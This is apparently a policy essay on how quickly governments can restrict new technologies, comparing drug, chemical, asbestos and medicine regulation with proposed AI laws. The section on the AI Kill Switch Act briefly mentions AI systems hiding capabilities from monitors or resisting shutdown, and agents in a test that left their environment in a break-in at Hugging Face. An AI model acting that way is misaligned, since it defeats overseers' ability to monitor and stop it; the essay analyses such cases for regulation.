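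| Novichok nerve agents (worldwide, 2020) | Poisoning in Salisbury, 4 March 2018 | Chemical Weapons Convention | Agreement that the chemicals fit the treaty's criteria | 826 days after the poisoning | None |

#### Laws that already covered the new technology

The calls in the first row told New Hampshire voters to stay home during a primary election. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephones and broadcasting, responded with the ruling *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). Congress had restricted calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice" in 1991. The FCC reasoned that a cloned voice is artificial because no person is speaking, so callers need the recipient's prior consent. The FCC mentioned scams and election interference but did not have to prove how much harm they caused.

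The 18 days slightly understate how long the FCC took. It had opened an inquiry the previous November and had already indicated that the 1991 law seemed to cover voice cloning. Nobody who commented on the inquiry opposed that conclusion. The law's wording also limits the ruling to telephone calls, so the ruling would not apply to a fake video of the president posted online.

The ruling is also easier to challenge than it was in 2024. NCLC's *Supreme Court TCPA Ruling Restricts FCC's Power* reports that in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that trial courts may reject the FCC's reading of the TCPA in civil enforcement cases. Judges owe the agency's interpretation only "appropriate respect", according to Manatt's *McLaughlin v. McKesson*. The FCC would probably still win on voice cloning, because the term "artificial voice"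 clearly describes it. An agency would have a weaker case if the wording of its statute described the capability less closely. The FCC has also proposed a definition of AI-generated calls and rules on disclosing them, this time through notice and comment.

Italy's data protection authority has been even quicker. In January 2025 it restricted the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek two days after sending the company questions about its use of personal data. That October it blocked Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude pictures, almost three months before the surge of Grok images. It could act in both cases because nearly every AI service processes personal data, which EU law had regulated for years. But each order named a single service, so the authority has to start again when a similar app appears.

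#### Lower standards for a limited time

Drug laws can't name a molecule that nobody has made yet, so governments need a way to add new ones. For an ordinary listing, the US government must assess eight factors and obtain a scientific evaluation from the health department, which can veto the listing. For a temporary listing, the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) considers only three of those factors, according to Drug Policy Facts: the drug's history and current pattern of abuse, the scope and significance of that abuse, and the risk to public health. A regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile still requires the DEA to publish its grounds at least 30 days before the temporary order takes effect.

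Courts can't review the temporary order itself, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the statute. The Supreme Court accepted this arrangement in *Touby v. United States* (1991), partly because a defendant can still challenge the order when prosecuted. This does little to help someone who wants to know whether a product is legal without risking prison.

Britain uses a low standard too, but its temporary drug ban is milder. The Home Secretary must consult expert advisers, and needs to find only that people are misusing the drug or are likely to, and that the misuse could be harmful. The ban makes it a crime to make or sell the drug, but not to possess it for personal use. A similar rule for AI might ban the sale of a model with a suspected capability while letting hospitals and laboratories that already have the model keep using it.

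The American control on mapping software used a category for items that officials want to restrict before they have worked out a permanent classification. The control took effect the day the government published it, and the public could comment afterwards. The government renewed it a year later. It covered only software with a graphical interface that lets a user pick out objects in satellite images and train a neural network to find more of them, so a company could escape the control by selling a version without the interface.

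The EU's securities regulator had to renew its ban on binary options every three months. Binary options are bets on whether the price of something will rise or fall, often within minutes, and most retail customers lost money on them. At the first renewal, the regulator exempted products on which investors could not lose their stake. It might have made the same correction to a permanent ban, but without a deadline.

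The nerve agents took longest because changing the treaty's lists requires agreement between governments. Russia, which Britain blamed for the Salisbury poisoning, had a say in the decision and submitted its own list of chemicals. In November 2019 the treaty's members adopted Russia's proposal and another from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands. The changes took effect in June 2020.

### General-purpose clauses

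It was already illegal to use Novichok agents as weapons before they were added to the lists. The Chemical Weapons Convention treats every toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose, such as medicine or industry, and the type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The named lists mainly determine which chemicals governments must declare and open to inspection, so the 826-day delay only postponed monitoring of the agents.

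A catch-all clause covers a new danger on the day someone invents it, but makes it harder for people to know in advance what is illegal. Britain accepted this tradeoff in its Psychoactive Substances Act 2016, after chemists had kept altering drug molecules faster than ministers could list them. The Act bans the supply of almost anything that people take for its effect on the mind, with exemptions for things like alcohol, caffeine and medicines.

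In August 2017, prosecutors lost cases under Britain's Psychoactive Substances Act against sellers of nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, after the defence argued that it was an exempt medicine because doctors use it as an anaesthetic. The Court of Appeal rejected that argument two months later. By then the Act had been in force for well over a year, and trial courts had still been unsure whether it covered one of the most popular drugs in the country. In 2023 the government also listed nitrous oxide by name under the older drug law.

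A legislature could similarly forbid anyone to release an AI model that gives substantial help with mass killing or with attacks on critical infrastructure. But the convention's test doesn't work well for AI models. Inspectors who find tonnes of a nerve agent can infer what it is for, whereas a general-purpose model has thousands of possible uses and one copy can serve them all. The clause would have to depend on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and a developer might not know whether releasing its model was legal until a court decided.

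Uncertainty about what is prohibited matters most when the penalty is prison. The EU's Charter requires criminal law to define offences clearly, and a similar American rule makes "could lead to" a weak point in the Sanders-Casar bill. A legislature could enforce the general clause through civil orders to withdraw a model, and keep criminal penalties for capabilities that the list names and defines. It could also let developers ask the regulator for a binding answer on whether a model is prohibited before they release it.

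### Proposals for changing AI definitions

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Representative Ted Lieu, would require large AI companies to be able to shut their systems down. It would initially cover systems trained with more than $100 million worth of computing power and run by companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to update the definitions of covered systems and companies by rule within 90 days of enactment and then every year, taking account of what the systems can do.

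The bill doesn't exempt these rules from notice and comment. A 30-day comment period would leave the department 60 days to draft the first rule and answer the comments, far less than agencies usually need. Courts have disagreed about whether a tight deadline from Congress counts as good cause for skipping notice and comment. *Loper Bright* would be less of a problem, because the bill expressly authorizes the Secretary to define these terms.

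The Secretary could also order a company to restrict or shut down a system after a "covered incident". Covered incidents include unintended behaviour that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. They also include cases where a system hides a capability from its monitors or resists being shut down, even if nobody gets hurt. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider and 60 days to go to a federal appeals court. The request to reconsider would not suspend the order, and the bill sets no expiry date for the order.

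The emergency power would not cover the exploit-writing model, however convincing the laboratory results, because the law doesn't count incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing." OpenAI might have argued that this exception covered the July break-in at Hugging Face, since the agents were taking part in a test. The government could answer that the exception is meant for controlled environments and the agents had left theirs. The Secretary can update which systems and companies the law covers, but not the definition of an incident, so Congress would have to settle that point.

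The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would leave much more control with Congress. It would forbid companies to release any system trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations unless they took part in a government testing programme. The Secretary of Energy could propose a better definition of the systems it covers, but the change would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it. A joint resolution needs the approval of both chambers and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto, so changing the definition would be about as hard as passing a new law.

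Congress can't copy the EU's system, in which either Parliament or the Council can stop a delegated act. The Supreme Court struck down a veto by a single chamber in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), holding that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law. Hawley and Blumenthal's approval requirement is one way to keep Congress involved without breaking that rule.

In Britain, a temporary drug order takes effect at once but lapses after 40 days unless both houses of Parliament approve it. Congress could pass a similar law, under which an agency's emergency ban would end on a set date unless Congress passed a resolution to continue it. The agency could then act in an emergency without waiting for a vote, but it couldn't keep the ban in place alone. The same condition could apply to the Commerce Secretary's emergency orders under the SAFE AI draft.

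International rules take even longer. Talks on autonomous weapons began under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which also bans blinding lasers. The convention works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments agreed to start developing rules, according to *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (Science Diplomat, 2026). Experts have two years to write a text, and governments haven't decided whether it will be binding. Several powerful armies already want autonomous weapons, which wasn't the case with blinding lasers when they were negotiated.

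### Taking an entry off the list

The Commission can remove a use from Annex III by delegated act, with the same three-month period for objections, but Article 7 makes it harder to remove a use than to add one. The Commission can add a use because it is as risky as the existing entries, but can remove one only if it "no longer poses any significant risks". A use whose risk has fallen by half might therefore stay on the list even though it would no longer qualify to be added.

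The Commission has more freedom to lighten duties on high-risk AI systems than to remove entries from the prohibited list in Article 5. The Digital Omnibus (amending text on EUR-Lex) now lets it limit some of the high-risk requirements for certain products where EU product-safety laws already give equivalent protection. The Commission has no similar power over Article 5, so even an obviously mistaken ban would stay until Parliament and the Council amended it.

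An expiry date reverses the burden of proof for removal, because the entry lapses unless someone justifies keeping it. In practice, temporarily banned drugs have rarely come off the list. Between 2012 and 2015, Britain issued temporary orders on methoxetamine (a ketamine substitute), the NBOMe and "Benzo Fury" families, a group of stimulants related to methylphenidate, and methiopropamine. All were later permanently controlled, the last two after a second temporary order.

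Most temporary drug bans in the United States have become permanent, but not all. The DEA temporarily banned two party drugs, BZP and TFMPP, in 2002. In 2004 it made the ban on BZP permanent and let the one on TFMPP lapse.

Legislators can also extend the deadline. In 2012 Congress raised the maximum length of a temporary listing from one year to two, and the possible extension from six months to a year, according to the statute's amendment notes on CustomsMobile. In February 2018 the DEA temporarily banned every chemical in a family related to fentanyl, including ones nobody had made. Congress extended that ban several times and made it permanent in July 2025, more than seven years after it began.

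Temporary bans may so often become permanent because officials chose drugs that really were dangerous, and later evidence confirmed it. Or the temporary ban may itself make a permanent one more likely, because a drug that is already illegal can be hard to study and have few defenders. The conversion rate isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the temporary ban on TFMPP lapsed, so conversion isn't automatic. A banned AI model would have richer defenders than a party drug, but outside researchers would have the same difficulty studying something they couldn't legally obtain.

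The EU regulator stopped renewing its temporary ban on binary options in July 2019, because by then most national regulators had adopted their own permanent restrictions. The temporary ban had given them time to prepare these.

### When speed is worth the mistakes

Regulators make more mistakes when they act quickly, and the cost of each mistake depends on how long it lasts. Suppose they are considering three AI capabilities, two harmful and one harmless. Each harmful one costs the public $10 million a month while it stays legal, and a ban on the harmless one would cost $5 million a month. If regulators take 24 months and make no mistakes, the delay costs 2 × 24 × $10 million, or $480 million. If they ban all three after one month, the delay costs $20 million. If the mistaken ban then expires after a year, it adds $60 million, for a total of $80 million.

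If nobody removes the mistaken entry, the fast procedure becomes more expensive than the slow one after 92 months. Its advantage also depends on regulators knowing roughly what is dangerous. If only one capability in eleven were harmful, the slow procedure would cost $240 million and the fast one $610 million, even if its bans expired after a year. A low interim standard therefore works better for exploit-writing, which laboratories can reproduce, than for a trait like deceptiveness, which nobody can measure well. If a catastrophe could happen in any month, the harm from delay could outweigh all these considerations.

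Fast procedures also take decisions away from elected legislators, which is one of Kapoor and Narayanan's reasons for calling an intervention "extraordinary". A minister who can shut down an AI system within hours can use that power against a company that criticised the government. The minister would have to give reasons, but reasons based on secret evidence are hard to check.

Legislators can reduce that danger by deciding the political questions in advance, as they did for Annex III. A law could name the capabilities that an agency may temporarily ban, specify the tests for them, and require at least two independent laboratories to reproduce the result. The agency could then act within days, and a judge reviewing the ban quickly would mainly need to check whether the laboratories had run the tests as the law specified.

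## What mistaken bans and late bans have cost

A fast procedure is worth having if regulators rarely ban harmless things, or if those mistakes do little harm compared with acting late. AI law is too new to show whether mistaken bans or late bans are more common. But governments have restricted chemicals, medicines and crops for decades, and researchers have tried to count the mistakes.

### Four false alarms among 88

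Critics of precaution often say it leads governments to restrict things that turn out to be safe. While preparing the first volume of *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2001), a European Environment Agency report on dangers that governments had ignored, the editors asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner did their own search for the second volume (2013) and reported it in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

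The researchers searched the literature for phrases such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm. They checked each one against scientific reviews, preferably by international bodies. A case counted as a false alarm only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk didn't exist.

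| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics looked at only one of several risks | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

All four false alarms happened in the United States. In 1971 the agriculture department had farmers plant extra maize because it expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1976 the government set out to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu that never spread. In 1977 it required cancer warnings on saccharin, an artificial sweetener. From the late 1960s the FDA stopped approving new uses of radiation to kill germs in food. Only the FDA's refusal kept a product off the market, so the study provides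 little evidence about bans.

Hansen and Tickner concluded that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed warnings. Their count can't show how often precaution goes wrong, because the 88 cases are alleged false alarms, most of them from a few books and reports. Nobody drew a sample of all precautionary rules and checked how they turned out.

The study also places the burden of proof on anyone who alleges a false alarm. It counts a case as a false alarm only if there is high confidence that the risk was absent, so it excludes uncertain cases. If all 32 uncertain cases proved harmless, the number of false alarms could rise from four to 36.

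The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the test for a real risk was much easier to pass. His *Regulatory False Positives* (2007) responded to an earlier version of the study, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). Cox objected that they had treated deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as true values, and ambiguous statistical associations as proven causes. Some entries on the 2013 list support his objection. Monosodium glutamate is listed as a real risk, although the FDA classes it as generally recognised as safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they published their criteria and remain confident that true false alarms are rare.

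They were less thorough about the harm the false alarms did. They write that delaying food irradiation had little effect on consumers, because better hygiene could achieve the same result. But they also cite a US government estimate that the benefits of irradiation would be more than twice its costs, and they don't estimate how many people fell ill during the delay from food that irradiation would have made safe.

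Acting on a false alarm can still be reasonable. The swine flu programme had a budget of $135 million, while the pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the country $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented the whole of a loss that size, it was worth the money once the chance of a pandemic exceeded about 2% to 3.5%. Many experts thought the chance was well above that. But about 40 million people got the vaccine, and between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disease, which implies 200 to 400 cases. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared, but officials thought distribution would then take too long.

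### Asbestos

British factory inspectors reported the harm done by asbestos dust in 1898. The EPA began work on a general ban in 1979, reviewed more than 100 studies and in 1989 issued a rule to ban most asbestos products in three stages. It estimated that the ban would save 202 lives, or 148 if lives saved later were given less weight, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

Two years later, a federal appeals court threw out most of the EPA's asbestos ban in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (5th Cir. 1991). The judges accepted that asbestos is toxic and causes cancer. The EPA lost because the Toxic Substances Control Act required it to use the "least burdensome" measure that would protect people adequately. The Act listed possible measures, from warning labels to a total ban, and to choose a ban the EPA had to show that every milder measure would leave too much risk.

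The EPA had compared only two situations, one with no further rules under the Act and one with no asbestos manufacture. It had considered labels and stricter workplace rules but never calculated how many lives they would save or what they would cost. It saw little point in doing so because it believed that no level of exposure was free of risk. The court replied that Congress had not asked the agency to reduce the risk to zero. So although the agency had plenty of evidence of harm, it failed to meet its burden of proving that lesser measures would not be enough.

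The judges also criticised the arithmetic. The EPA had counted only the lives the ban would save by 2000, although a 20-year-old who started work at the time of the ruling would remain at risk for decades after that. Counting a longer period would probably have helped the agency's case. The EPA had also refused to weigh the dangers of asbestos substitutes, some of which also cause cancer. And the cost per life saved varied greatly between products. It would be roughly $2 million to $5 million overall, but $43 million to $76 million for asbestos pipe.

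After the court clarified its ruling in an order reproduced by the Environmental Law Reporter (1992), the EPA could keep its ban on new uses and on products that had already left the market. The agency didn't repeat the analysis for the rest of the ban. Rothschild (2024) writes that people long considered the Act a "dead letter".

In 2016 Congress deleted the statute's "least burdensome" requirement and told the EPA to ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical's risk is unreasonable. If it is, the agency must restrict the chemical until the risk is no longer unreasonable, though it must still consider cost when choosing the restrictions. In March 2024 the EPA used the new law to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of asbestos that American companies still imported. Companies have years to phase out some of those uses.

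That ban is still in force. The EPA began reconsidering it in 2025 but stopped that July, according to *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026). The chemical industry challenged the ban in court as too strict, while a union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA*, decided on 19 November 2026, the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges without examining the EPA's evidence, because none of the challengers had properly proved that the rule injured them or their members.

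The evidence might not have held up in court. In September another panel of the same court had struck down an EPA rule that prohibited 40 of the 53 uses of methylene chloride, a solvent (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The judges found that the agency's risk assessment was not supported by substantial evidence (Bergeson, 2026, *The East Fork Decision*). That summer a court in Washington was more lenient under a hazardous waste statute. It let the EPA act on a possible danger, provided the danger was "serious and real, not hypothesized", according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

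By the EPA's own estimate, the 1991 decision against its asbestos ban led to a few hundred deaths at most by 2000. Mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, killed about 2,600 Americans in 2015, but it takes decades to develop, so most of them had breathed in the dust long before the EPA issued the ban in 1989. American consumption of asbestos had already fallen by more than 90% from its 1973 peak, largely because of lawsuits and workplace rules. Far more people died because governments did so little in the decades when asbestos use was growing.

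To meet the 1991 test for the exploit-writing model, a regulator would need to estimate how many attacks would still happen if the developer checked customers' identities and monitored their accounts. The European Commission set a similar test for a ban on emotion recognition at borders.

### Slow medicines and Golden Rice

For medicines, researchers have mostly worried about the opposite error, keeping useful drugs from patients. After Congress tightened drug approval in 1962, the number of new drugs reaching American patients each year fell by more than half. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that patients had lost more from this decline than they gained by avoiding useless drugs. But the law wasn't the decline's only cause. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United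 States during the 1960s, and about threefold in Britain, which had no such law. By that comparison, American regulation roughly halved the number of new drugs per dollar of research.

Some drugs also reached Britain years before the United States, a delay that the pharmacologist William Wardell called the "drug lag". He estimated that one of them, practolol, could save 10,000 Americans a year by preventing second heart attacks. Britain later restricted practolol because it damaged some patients' eyes and the lining of their abdomens. Other drugs of the same type turned out to protect the heart without those effects, and the FDA approved one for this purpose in 1981. The wait for such a drug had therefore harmed American patients, although the FDA had been right to hesitate over practolol.

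Better data came from a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire reviewers, in return for meeting deadlines. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed all the harm from drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons to faster reviews, they estimated that at most 56,000 years were lost, which is 40% of their lowest estimate of the years saved. However, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in the same year that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later.

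Golden Rice is a more disputed case. In 2000 scientists announced that they had genetically modified rice to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014) that India's delay in approving the rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life over a decade.

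Their estimate assumes that farmers could have grown the rice from the early 2000s, but the anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties that yielded well. The original rice contained little beta-carotene, and scientists did not publish a much richer version until 2005. In 2017 Indian researchers reported that when they bred one version into a popular local variety, the plants were stunted and pale. Supporters of the estimate can answer that strict rules on field trials also slowed the breeding, but nobody has separated the effect of the rules from that of the technical problems. The 1.4 million figure is better read as the benefit of having a working crop ten years earlier, rather than as the harm done by regulation.

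The Philippines approved Golden Rice for farming in 2021, but an appeals court revoked the permit in 2024 because it thought scientists still disagreed about the rice's safety. Hansen and Tickner also class genetically modified organisms as uncertain. In 2016, the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the genetically modified foods then on sale and found no substantiated evidence that they were less safe to eat than other foods.

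### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Economists have measured some costs of Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. Italians lost access at the start of April and got it back four weeks later, after OpenAI gave users more information and more control over their data. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) followed more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared the change in Italian users' output after the ban with the change among users in Austria and France, who kept access.

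The study's headline result, that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, covers only software releases by users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profile. A release is a finished version that a programmer publishes for others to use. Such a user had about a 2.4% chance of publishing one on a given day, and the ban reduced that chance by 1.2 percentage points. Allowing for sampling error, the fall could have been anywhere from about 10% to 90%. Three broader measures of activity showed no clear change, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation. The effect on releases disappeared over the next three working days.

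The main table reports 16 such comparisons, and only this one was significant at the usual 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 comparisons. Kreitmeir and Raschky preferred releases as their measure, which makes a chance result less likely, but this is still weak support for any claim that the ban halved programmers' productivity.

Many Italians got round the ban. Google searches about virtual private networks, which can make a user appear to be in another country, jumped by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day. Use of Tor bridges, hard-to-block entry points to a network for anonymous browsing, was about 9% higher over the week. Kreitmeir and Raschky think programmers lost time looking for workarounds and then carried on as before. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), a larger study of the same ban, notes that GitHub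 Copilot, a coding assistant that used OpenAI's technology, also remained legal. The study found that less experienced programmers briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones got slower at routine tasks.

*Beyond Code* (2025) puts the immediate fall in Italian programmers' productivity at 8.7%, averaged over the whole Italian sample, including people who got round the ban. If only half the sample lost access, productivity among those who did would have fallen by about 17%.

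Italy's ban did little harm to output partly because it was easy to evade, which also means it protected users' data less than it seemed to. A ban that nobody could evade would reduce output more but protect data better. The studies measured only output and put no value on the privacy changes OpenAI made to get the service restored, so we can't tell from them whether the ban was a mistake.

American states have since banned a use with higher stakes. In August 2025 Illinois prohibited companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Such a ban could keep people from a treatment that helps them. In a 2025 trial at Dartmouth College, researchers randomly assigned 210 adults to either four weeks with a therapy chatbot called Therabot or a waiting list. Symptoms fell by about half on average among users with depression, considerably more than on the waiting list.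 But staff monitored the conversations for signs of danger, which a commercial app might not do.

The effects of the Illinois law will be harder to measure than those of Italy's ban. Suicides are rare, people seldom report that they went without help, and residents can still talk to a general chatbot about their depression. Utah is a useful comparison because it allows mental-health chatbots but requires them to disclose that they are AI and limits what companies can do with users' data. Researchers could compare the two states over several years to learn how much a milder rule achieves, which the EPA failed to show for asbestos.

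### Errors that nobody can see

It is often possible to count the victims of a late ban, but nobody can identify the people a timely ban saved, so the danger it averted may look exaggerated. Americans know what Frances Kelsey prevented by holding up thalidomide only because other countries sold it. If every country had refused the drug, someone might now list thalidomide as a false alarm.

The harm from mistaken bans is also hard to see. Patients who would have been saved by an unapproved drug usually never hear of it, while patients injured by an approved drug can testify before Congress. This gives drug regulators a reason to be too cautious. There is also pressure against precaution. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes businesses that oppose it because of its short-term costs, and scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something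 causes harm.

A ban can also stop people from discovering that it was a mistake. The FDA banned cyclamate, a sweetener, in 1969 after some rats developed bladder tumours, and proposed to ban saccharin in 1977 for a similar reason. Congress blocked the saccharin ban and required a warning label, so people went on using it while scientists studied it. They found that the effect in rats didn't apply to humans, and Congress removed the label in 2000. Cyclamate is still banned in the United States, although the European Union allows it and the FDA's cancer committee concluded in 1984 that it didn't cause cancer. Hansen and Tickner count saccharin as a false alarm and cyclamate as uncertain. Saccharin, which stayed on sale, had millions of American consumers and an industry with reasons to show that it was safe.

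When countries set different rules, some of these errors become visible, as they did with thalidomide. If the European Union bans an AI use that Britain permits, researchers can compare the results. They could make no such comparison if every country banned superintelligence, or if every country allowed it. Regulators could still collect some of the missing evidence by permitting supervised research, recording who applies for exemptions and why, and investigating near misses.

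The record from chemicals and medicines also contains no danger that could have killed everyone, so the average harm it shows is a poor guide to catastrophes that have never happened before. It is more useful for ordinary bans, where the harm from a mistake has depended heavily on substitutes. Shoppers who worried about saccharin could choose sugar, but a heart patient waiting for a beta-blocker often had nothing as good. Before banning the exploit-writing model, regulators could test how good the substitutes are by having security teams check the same programs with and without it. A mistaken ban would do fairly little harm if fuzzers and human experts find most of the same flaws. If they miss many of the serious ones, the ban would leave those flaws open to any attacker who has a similar model.
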